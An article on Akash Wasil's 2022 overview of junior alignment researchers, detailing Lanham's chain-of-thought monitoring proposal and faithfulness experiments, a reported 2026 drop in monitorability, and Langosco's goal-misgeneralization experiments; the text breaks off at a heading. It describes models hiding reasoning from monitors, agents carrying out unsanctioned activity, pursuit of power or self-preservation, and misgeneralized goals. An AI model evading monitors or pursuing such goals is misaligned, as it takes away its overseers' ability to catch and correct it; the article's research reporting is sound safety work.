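# Akash Wasil's 2022 overview of promising work by junior alignment researchers

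## The post, its author and how the work was chosen

*An overview of some promising work by junior alignment researchers* is a post of roughly 900 words that Akash Wasil published on 26 December 2022. Wasil had come to AI safety from a doctoral programme in clinical psychology. He described four pieces of research from that year, added a line or two on three more, and argued that junior researchers were doing work that deserved wider recognition. By "junior" he meant people who had got involved in the field, or produced their first major work, in about the past year.

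The post appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research is first published as blog posts, and on the EA Forum, its counterpart for the effective altruism movement. It also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong with restricted membership.

### Alignment research in late 2022

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says these systems should also avoid harmful side effects, and people should still be able to oversee and control them.

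The problem is hard because developers do not write out a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They adjust a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the system does well in training. A language model learns to write and answer questions by predicting what comes next in huge quantities of text. In reinforcement learning, a system acts by trial and error and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Both methods cover only a limited range of situations, called the training distribution. A system that did well in training may still behave badly when it is "out of distribution", meaning in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

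Companies were already combining the two methods in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a language model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from around that time, bluntly summarises the leading laboratories' plans to push human feedback as far as it would go, use smarter AI systems to help people supervise, and then get barely aligned systems to do alignment research when time ran short. The essay calls this probably the nearest thing to a plausible plan, and the lack of a better one embarrassing.

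Wasil thought newcomers to the field plainly didn't know what everyone else was working on, and his conversations with senior researchers suggested that they didn't know either. People assumed otherwise because the field was small. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), which Wasil went on to recommend, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland began from the same complaint that nobody had written a good guide to who was doing what, and why.

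Newcomers could enter the field through SERI MATS, a mentorship programme that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative helped to run. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the call for its second round, offered a summer in Berkeley, California, with an established researcher as mentor. Possible mentors included Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Beth Barnes. Applicants needed roughly the knowledge covered in an introductory reading course on AI safety, and had to answer questions specific to the mentor they wanted. According to *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*, the call for a later round, selected scholars would spend two months in Berkeley at 40 hours a week, on a stipend that had historically been $16,000. They would have only an hour or two a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, and the organisers expected them to develop their own research direction. Tamera Lanham,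 the first researcher on Wasil's list, worked out her proposal in this programme.

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, supported the second SERI MATS cohort with three grants totalling $1,008,127, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. That is modest compared with the £27 million that the Alignment Project, a more recent coalition, has for alignment research, according to UK AISI. SERI MATS later became an independent organisation called MATS. Its profile, *Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars*, describes the risk from unaligned AI as the world's most urgent and "talent-constrained" problem. If capable people are the scarce input, then noticing good newcomers early is useful in itself, which is roughly the premise of Wasil's post.

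### What Wasil picked and what he praised

Wasil opened by naming three works that he expected every reader to know. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including things its overseers cannot check. Natural abstractions is the hypothesis that very different minds, human or artificial, will settle on many of the same high-level concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* studies how a small neural network can store more features than it has neurons. He contrasted these with the work of a new cohort whose names most readers would not know.

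| Work | What Wasil said for it |
|---|---|
| Tamera Lanham: externalized reasoning oversight, which means having a language model reason in readable text and checking that text | A new route to an old problem |
| Lauro Langosco: goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent out of distribution but pursues the wrong goal | A known worry made concrete and tested in existing systems |
| Larsen and Lifland: survey of technical alignment research | Willingness to take in the whole field and to criticise senior people |
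| Shoshannah Tekofsky: "naive hypotheses" on how to solve alignment | Thinking before reading |
| *Brief mention:* Vivek Hebbar | Wasil looked forward to seeing more from him |
| *Brief mention:* Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, shard theory (an account of how a learning system acquires values) | Kept off the main list because "junior" did not feel right |
| *Brief mention:* Steven Byrnes, a series on the safety of brain-like AI | Wasil had not read it, but people he knew had found it useful |

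Little of Wasil's praise concerns results. He did not expect work like Langosco's to solve alignment directly, and he thought it obvious that none of Tekofsky's ideas was likely to work. He came nearest to a forecast with Lanham, writing that "in the limit" her technique could give researchers a new way to interpret language models. Otherwise he praised habits. All four entries end with a wish that more people would do the same kind of thing, such as looking for an alternative when everyone was studying a network's internals, or writing down their own guesses before absorbing everyone else's. The list can therefore be checked against later events by asking whether the ideas worked, which is easier to establish but was mostly not what Wasil was counting on, or by asking whether the habits were good and whether anybody adopted them.

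Wasil also wrote that the recent rise in attention to alignment gave him some hope that an "unknown genius" might emerge. (He did not say what had caused the rise, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four weeks earlier.) This hope fits a little awkwardly with the list that follows, because anyone Wasil already knew and had read was not really unknown, and a list of people in or near the Berkeley research scene was unlikely to turn up a genius outside it. The list better fits his second, more modest reason, that several junior researchers seemed to have a lot of potential and would do more as they gained experience and influence.

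The label "junior" was also loose. Wasil decided that it did not suit Pope and Turner, and their role as mentors in the winter 2022 round of SERI MATS supports that decision. But Hebbar was a mentor in the same round, and Wasil named him as someone to watch two months after applications for it had closed on 24 October.

### Friends, published work and large teams

Wasil was open about how partial the selection was. The caveat that matters most for anyone judging the list in hindsight is that it favours people he knew; he was friends with several of them. The ties are easy to trace:

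- He had interviewed both Lanham and Tekofsky in the preceding weeks, and he linked to the interviews from the post.
- Larsen and Lifland thank him for comments on their survey.
- Larsen was also his co-author on two guides for newcomers.
- Lanham's own post on externalized reasoning thanks Hebbar as a flatmate.

Langosco is the one main pick where no such tie is evident.

The picks may still be good, since somebody who spends his weeks talking to new researchers and reading their drafts is well placed to see good work before others do. But their later success is weaker evidence of Wasil's judgement, because people who were already living among alignment researchers, with mentors and readers for their drafts, had a better than average chance of doing well whoever made the list. To separate Wasil's judgement from these advantages, one would need to know which other newcomers he had read and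 passed over, and he did not say.

Wasil also accepted that his list would miss unfinished research and research that its authors could not make public. He still thought it healthy for a research field to have written output that people can share, and he wished alignment researchers published more.

He also conceded that the list underrepresented the work of juniors inside large teams. His examples were contributors to two projects at Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit: causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what a neural network computes, and a study of how a language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. This omission is probably bigger than it looks, because an outsider can easily credit a blog post to its one author, but mainly colleagues can see what a junior researcher contributed to a paper with many authors. Readers can attribute each of the four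 main picks to one or two people. Langosco's paper had several co-authors, but Wasil presented it under a single name.

### The post among Wasil's guides for newcomers

Wasil called the list incomplete and asked readers to add other work in the comments. On the EA Forum nobody commented at all.

Scores on the Alignment Forum allow a rough comparison, because Wasil soon included the post in a reading list there, *Leveling Up* (Orpheus16, 2023), published under what is now his account name. The list has eleven pieces for people starting out in alignment research, six of them written or co-written by Wasil. The overview of junior researchers has a score of 1, the lowest of the eleven, and no comments. Larsen and Lifland's survey, also on the list, has a score of 95 and 21 comments, and Tekofsky's hypotheses have a score of 21. On that site, then, two of the works Wasil recommended got much more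 attention than his recommendation. The forum counts only its own members' votes and comments, and readers on LessWrong may have been warmer.

The rest of the collection shows what else Wasil was doing that winter. He had written about the qualities that mentors value in junior researchers and about resources that newcomers should know. With co-authors, he had produced eleven heuristics for choosing a research project, a list of seven traps for new researchers, and a "cheat sheet" to the organisations in the field. The introduction to *Leveling Up* is aimed at people with up to about two years' experience. Wasil admits there that he "cherry-picked" the contents and that they lean towards his own writing. The material is about ways of thinking and leaves technical content to existing courses. For the epigraph, he chose a remark by the researcher Abram Demski, who hoped that readers would help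 solve the problem and "not just follow directions or read what's already been written", which is close to what Wasil had praised in Tekofsky.

Read alongside the other guides, the overview is more a set of examples to copy than a set of predictions. Those guides told newcomers in general terms how to behave, while the overview pointed to people who were already behaving that way.

### From newcomers' guides to AI policy

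Wasil did not stay with technical alignment for long. According to the profile *Akash Wasil* from TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in the US Congress as advisers, he first researched technology for improving mental health care at the University of Pennsylvania, then turned to technology policy and national security after learning about the pace of progress in frontier AI. In the post, he was assessing machine learning research without having trained in the field, which may be part of why he wrote more about how people approached problems than about whether their techniques were sound.

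In May and June 2023, five or six months after the post, Wasil held about 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers. In EA Forum comments that gave part of his reasoning, he said that efforts to raise awareness and win political support were more neglected than work on concrete proposals. Some people in AI governance thought good proposals were the main shortage, and Wasil agreed that proposals needed work. He sorted them into four levels of concreteness. The lowest was a bare goal, and the highest was a licence requirement with a set threshold for training compute and drafts of the forms that laboratories would fill in. He argued that people could usefully start talking to lawmakers well before a proposal reached the highest level. He considered the idea of a federal agency to regulate the leading laboratories already concrete enough to build support around.

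He remained interested in how the field trains people. In a comment on a write-up from MATS, he asked which of its scholars' work the team was proudest of and how it defined "good" alignment research. He also asked whether the programme was less valuable now that many people expected advanced AI sooner than they had when it began. That last question also applies to his own list, because backing people for their potential makes most sense if they have years to develop it.

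During this period Wasil worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, and at two organisations that campaign for regulation, the Center for AI Policy and Control AI. He also supervised research fellows in a Cambridge programme and co-wrote a paper on how countries could verify compliance with international agreements on AI. Lawfare's profile *Akash Wasil* lists him as a senior research associate at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, working on AI and national security.

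In 2025 Wasil became a TechCongress fellow. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists him among fourteen fellows and places him on the majority staff of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, where he worked on AI, semiconductors and export controls. That December, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) named five fellows from the group who had taken permanent jobs as congressional staff. Wasil was not one of them, and the fellowship is his last known post.

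## Tamera Lanham: checking a language model's written reasoning

Lanham posted her proposal for externalized reasoning oversight on LessWrong on 3 August 2022, a little under five months before Wasil's list. Researchers had recently found that language models did better at logic and mathematics if they first wrote out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought. Techniques of this kind had just raised the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to 50.3%. Lanham thought that if a model had to "think out loud" before it answered, an overseer could, before anyone acted on the answer, check the reasoning for plans to deceive people or gain power.

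She was mainly worried about convergent instrumental goals, such as self-preservation or acquiring power. These help with almost any other goal, so a system might come to pursue them whatever its developers wanted. Checking only final answers gives weak protection, since a deceptive model could produce answers that look fine. Lanham expected stronger guarantees from checking the reasoning that led to the answer.

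### Three conditions

All this assumes that the written reasoning really led to the answer. Lanham therefore set three conditions: researchers must be able to test whether a model's reasoning is authentic, build models whose reasoning is authentic, and oversee that reasoning.

She admitted that "authentic" was vague. She meant it to cover whatever people would need to trust that bad reasoning could not go undetected. Researchers now mostly speak of faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer. Her ideas for tests started from the fact that an overseer can edit the reasoning as well as read it. If someone changes a step and the answer stays the same, that step probably contributed little to the answer. She kept her specific ideas in a separate document behind a small puzzle, to keep web scrapers from adding them to a future model's training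 data. She wrote that the tests, even combined, were far from foolproof.

Lanham had two tentative ideas for building authentic reasoners:

- **A shallower model.** A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the number of layers limits how many steps in a row it can work out internally before it has to write something down. With fewer layers, more of the work should have to happen in the text.
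- **An adversary.** A second network would try to work out the final answer from the model's internal state while the model was still reasoning. Training the model to make this second network fail should leave less of the answer settled in advance.

She also required that such models be reasonably competitive with mainstream ones, because otherwise they would not be a real alternative.

Automated tools could scan the reasoning of a model in use and, if they found a problem, block the resulting action and raise an alarm. These tools could be simpler than the model they checked. Developers could also train the model towards reasoning that human raters approved of. Lanham was wary of this training because the model might learn to disguise its reasoning instead of changing it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report for the Institute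 for AI Policy and Strategy, treats training that penalises particular content in the chain of thought as a known hazard for the same reason.

### Objections from readers

The most fundamental objection in the comments was that harm may come as a side effect. One commenter argued that when humans drive a species to extinction, they usually do so by changing its environment for some unrelated purpose. An AI system designing a fusion generator might never think about the people it endangered, so the overseer would find no incriminating thought and would have to predict the consequences of a complicated plan unaided. Lanham replied that this failure did not depend on reasoning that people would disapprove of, and that she was trying to address one particularly pernicious danger among many. That seems a fair reply, but it narrows the proposal considerably, because even if the proposal succeeded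 completely, the overseer would have an honest account of a plan whose effects nobody had worked out.

Another worry was that a model that has to justify every step may lose to one that does not, because many decisions are easier to make than to justify. Another reader agreed that this was the main concern, and expected large models trained end to end to win in the long run. But they saw some hope in mathematics and programming, where reasoning is easy to write down and where success might be enough for AI to transform the economy.

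Readers also pointed out that training a model on whether its conclusions are correct rewards whatever text helps it get them right. The text could then drift from ordinary language, packing in more information per word or expressing concepts that people have no words for. Penalising the drift might only keep the text looking like human reasoning. There is now some evidence of this drift. Davies and Bearman cite research in which frontier models used words in ways unnatural to human readers, and they note that OpenAI published plain-language "translations" alongside the reasoning of some of its agents.

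One commenter doubted that the first condition made the problem any easier, because showing that the text reveals everything relevant in a model's internal process might be as hard as eliciting latent knowledge, one of the well-known problems Wasil opened his post with. The 2023 experiments did not remove this difficulty, but they showed how much researchers could learn despite it.

By the time Wasil interviewed her in December 2022, Lanham was a research resident at Anthropic. She told him she had become more worried that ordinary advances in capability would make the approach useless, because some other technique might let a model use more computation on hard questions without leaving a readable record. She still thought it worth having a few people work on the assumption that models would keep writing out their reasoning, so that the research would be ready if they did.

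### Testing faithfulness in 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea of editing the reasoning into experiments. The researchers used a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. The model answered questions from eight multiple-choice tasks, and the researchers collected 100 samples of its reasoning for each question. A typical sample was about four sentences long.

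In one question, the model had to work out what percentage of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model wrote that the answer was 24% of 30%, or 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The paper describes this as picking the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The inserted error changed the model's answer, which is good evidence that it was using its written reasoning.

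Lanham and colleagues ran four tests, each aimed at a different way in which reasoning could mislead a reader:

- **Truncating.** They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer is already the same as the final one, the remaining text may be a justification added after the fact.
- **Adding a mistake.** They inserted an error, as in the television example, and checked whether the answer changed.
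- **Paraphrasing.** Another model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the exact wording.
- **Filler text.** They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy did not rise, so extra time to compute did not by itself explain why reasoning helped.

Results on the first two tests varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions (OpenBookQA and the two versions of ARC), it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The last column below summarises the truncation test. A score of zero would mean that cutting the reasoning short never changed the answer.

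| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Truncation score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The written reasoning probably had little effect on the science questions because the model could already answer them without it. But even when a model's answers depend on its reasoning, they aren't necessarily more accurate. On LogiQA the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it made accuracy worse.

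The results for model size were less encouraging. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters often relied on their reasoning less, probably because they were not good enough to use it. In addition problems, too, the reasoning mattered less as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. The team concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a weaker model than the best available. This complicates Lanham's original plan, which needed models that were both authentic and competitive.

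The researchers acknowledge that their tests could rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but could not confirm that any piece of reasoning was faithful, because nobody had independent access to the model's real internal process. An answer that depends on the written reasoning can also depend on things the reasoning leaves out.

According to the paper, which has many authors, Lanham led the project, drafted the text and ran all the experiments. She summarised it and a companion paper in a LessWrong post, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, on 18 July 2023. The post is the latest work listed on her LessWrong profile.

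### From side bet to standard practice

Lanham bet that language models would continue to use written reasoning, and they did. Companies began to train models to reason at length before answering, and the chain of thought became a normal part of the strongest systems. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI wrote that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

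Interest had also spread well beyond a few alignment researchers. In 2025 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and elsewhere published a joint position paper that recommended more research and investment in chain-of-thought monitoring, alongside other safety methods. They warned that monitorability "may be fragile" and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Tomek Korbak, the paper's first author, explained the basis for optimism in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. The standard architecture can do only so much computation internally, he said, so sufficiently complicated reasoning has to pass through visible text.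 Lanham's idea of a shallower model had relied on the same limit on internal computation.

Early measurements were fairly reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research behind OpenAI's December 2025 announcement, found most frontier models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used at the time.

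In 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out unsanctioned activity in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity, but the system was not running at the time.

### The decline in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's president said people might eventually see it as the start of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). In the system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman quote the company as describing "a substantial decrease". OpenAI had seen no evidence of messages hidden in the reasoning, but it extended its monitoring for misalignment to all outside use of the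 model with tools, which required significant computing power. The Stack reported that UK AISI reviewed the model independently and also found it more opaque than earlier ones.

The decline extended beyond OpenAI, although it was uneven. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, but still found its reasoning legible and informative. Newer models are generally better able to shape what they write in their reasoning, though Google DeepMind found no increase in this ability in Argon.

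People disagree about the cause. OpenAI said in September that monitorability falls as capability rises, and that neither Astra's architecture nor direct training pressure on its reasoning was responsible. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical post on LessWrong, accepts that capability explains much of the fall but argues that the drop is too large to fit the existing trend. It also suggests that training data may now contain many examples of laboratories monitoring chains of thought, a possible cause that OpenAI had not considered.

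OpenAI followed with a broader study of causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November. Its authors included Korbak and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had also signed the 2025 warning, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The researchers measured how much a model can do without writing its reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and some changes of architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

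These are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, as OpenAI acknowledges, and a model that can control its reasoning may never use that ability to mislead anyone. So the result does not contradict the earlier finding on reinforcement learning. It does weaken the simple explanation that capability alone is to blame, because developers choose the architecture and training data. But better text prediction is nearly the whole purpose of training a language model, and the researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

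UK AISI published its own results on 2 December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A Chinese news report on the institute's blog post, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best model tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

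*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate but broadly similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes on a wider range of tasks. It also cites an earlier UK AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics. The uncertainty is large, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite. I would put more weight on the size of the jump than on the exact number.

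The change came much sooner than expected. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had found a limit of about three minutes for unwritten reasoning and projected that it would reach 25 minutes by 2030. Redwood Research thought three minutes might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not enough for complex, long-term plans to seek power. Longer unwritten reasoning weakens that reassurance and is close to what Lanham had feared in December 2022.

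### Can developers make models easier to monitor?

Some evidence suggests that they can. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though the developer pays more for computing. The companion to Lanham's 2023 paper found that splitting a question into smaller questions made the reasoning more faithful on her team's measures. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less in the more powerful ones.

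Training a model to be monitorable is a less proven idea. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes ways to make models do more of their reasoning in text, so that systems that reason in unreadable internal states do not displace them. This is close to Lanham's second condition, and the paper criticizes the comparatively little effort spent on the problem. It predicts what such training would do but has not yet demonstrated the effect.

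Davies and Bearman approach the problem from the side of disclosure. They set out five conditions on which chain-of-thought monitoring depends, and most of them correspond to something in Lanham's proposal:

| Lanham's conditions, 2022 | Davies and Bearman's conditions, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test whether the reasoning is authentic | The reasoning exists in text and is necessary for complex tasks; people can read it; it is faithful |
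| Build models whose reasoning is authentic | No direct equivalent |
| Oversee the reasoning | The monitor catches harmful behaviour |
| Assumed as the main advantage of the approach | Reading the reasoning adds something to watching actions alone |

Lanham was listing things for researchers to build, while Davies and Bearman want developers to report whether the conditions still hold, so their scheme has no direct equivalent to building authentic reasoners. They separately require that the reasoning be necessary. This is especially useful after Astra, because a chain of thought can be readable and accurate about what it covers while more of the reasoning happens outside it. For faithfulness, they recommend several tests, including paraphrasing, for which they cite Lanham and colleagues.

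They looked for a measure of each condition in the public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each measure appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company had reported them all. Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will make it embarrassing for companies to let monitorability decline. They concede that embarrassment may not be enough, because OpenAI reported the decline in Astra, drew heavy criticism for it and released the model anyway.

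## Lauro Langosco: systems that competently pursue the wrong goal

Three of Wasil's four main picks were blog posts, and the other was a paper at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play simple video games, then moved an object and found that the agents went skilfully to the wrong place.

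Langosco was a doctoral student at Cambridge. The research programme AI Safety Camp had brought the team together. Langosco and Jack Koch independently proposed demonstrating the failure, and Lee Sharkey thought up the central experiment. The first version of the paper came out in May 2021, a year and a half before Wasil's list.

### Telling three failures apart

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained by reinforcement learning earns little reward out of distribution because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. The paper calls the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward the agent appears to optimize the behavioural objective.

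Two other failures are easy to confuse with it:

| Failure | Did the designer reward the right thing? | Is the agent still competent? | Score on the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability generalization failure | Yes | No | Low |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Wrongly specified reward | No | Yes | High |

The last column shows how goal misgeneralization differs from a badly chosen reward. An agent with a badly chosen reward does what the designer rewarded but not what the designer wanted, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal does badly even by the reward it was trained on, so perfecting that reward would not necessarily help. Langosco and colleagues consider this more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

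"Appears to optimize" is vague, so the paper also gives a formal test, based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. It compares two explanations of an agent's path through its environment, written τ. On one explanation, the path comes from something pursuing a reward *R*. On the other, it comes from a "device" *d*, a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. Each explanation averages over many possible rewards or rules, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand (η):

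$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

An agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, a goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed rule does.

The team checked this on a small grid with paths they had written. When a path led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from a goal-directed agent. For a path that wandered at random unless it hit a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. This is a fairly easy check, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the video games the researchers had to rely on watching the agents and running further experiments.

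### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

They then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

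The 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the coin's placement, so the team trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. With 2% of levels changed, the agents went after the coin far more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the researchers also estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, so they may have been slightly drawn to it. But *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reported a small advantage in its own standard agent and suggested that skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends could plausibly explain it.

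Another possible explanation was that the agent had learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. To test this, the team made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through to the other side.

The agent's estimate of future reward did not match this behaviour. The training method uses an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although the agent was rewarded for neither. This makes it harder to describe the system as having a single goal.

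### Mazes, keys and chests

The other experiments varied which features the agent could learn to pursue. In one maze game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept running to that corner after the cheese had moved. In another version, which tested appearance instead of position, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't established whether colour or shape mattered, so this was a failure only if the designer meant it to pursue lines.

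In the keys-and-chests game, every chest needs a key and only opening chests earns a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it got distracted by the pictures of keys in its inventory, at the top of the screen, and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them.

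This example seems closest to the worry about advanced AI, because the agent has come to pursue something that was useful only as a means. The paper compares it to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

### DeepMind's broader definition

Rohin Shah, who had advised Langosco's team and suggested the name "goal misgeneralization", published a companion paper with colleagues at DeepMind in October 2022. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from reinforcement learning to any system that learns. It also added the condition that the system must be able to carry out the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, the paper classifies the failure as one of capability.

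One of their examples came from an existing research project. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. The DeepMind team then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new bot and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving.

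Another example used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers showed it ten sample dialogues, in each of which the model had to ask for two unknown numbers before working out a sum. They then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, and it asked, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to always ask a question before answering.

Shah and colleagues were less sure about InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned to be informative from innocent questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the same answer in training, in which case the reward was at fault. Anyone can check what earned points in CoinRun, but it can be hard to tell which failure has occurred in a language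 model trained on thousands of human judgements.

The DeepMind team also repeated the CoinRun experiment and confirmed that more varied training prevented the failure. They acknowledged that many of their examples were designed to go wrong and so provide little evidence of how often such failures occur in practice. Langosco's games have the same limitation.

### A goal or a habit?

Neither definition requires the system to have anything like a desire. Shah and colleagues say this explicitly, and count a system as having a goal if its behaviour in a given setting amounts to doing some task well. A sceptic could reply that an agent that runs to the right has only a habit, and that calling it a "goal" makes the result sound more alarming than it is.

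*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the internals of one of the maze networks that Langosco's team had trained. Alex Turner supervised the project, which drew on shard theory. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

The researchers ran this network through about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at some point between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of them, so it did not simply ignore the cheese. However, its training had been a little more varied than in the original experiment, where the cheese was always in the same spot.

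Three measures of distance predicted what the network would do with 82% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the point of choice to the cheese mattered even after the team accounted for the number of steps, though only the number of steps would matter to an efficient planner. The network behaved more as if it were attracted to the sight of nearby cheese, even when a wall stood in the way.

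They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, and eleven of these channels appeared to track where the cheese was. The team tested this by replacing the values in those channels with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

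Changing one number out of 32,768 often sent the mouse to a spot the researchers had picked. This did not work everywhere, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

These results count against the idea that the network had merely learned a habit. A network that had only memorized "go up and right" would not need a movable marker for the cheese, and editing the marker would not redirect it. The results also count against the idea that it had a single wrong goal, which the formal definition might suggest. The network had learned something of both the right goal and the wrong one, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued. Mini and colleagues describe it as having several goals that depend on context, which seems fair.

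The team understood the network's attraction to the corner less well than its attraction to the cheese, even though its attraction to the wrong place most needed explaining. They could make the network more attracted to the corner by adding a pattern of activity, but subtracting the pattern did not make it less attracted.

### Who picked up the problem

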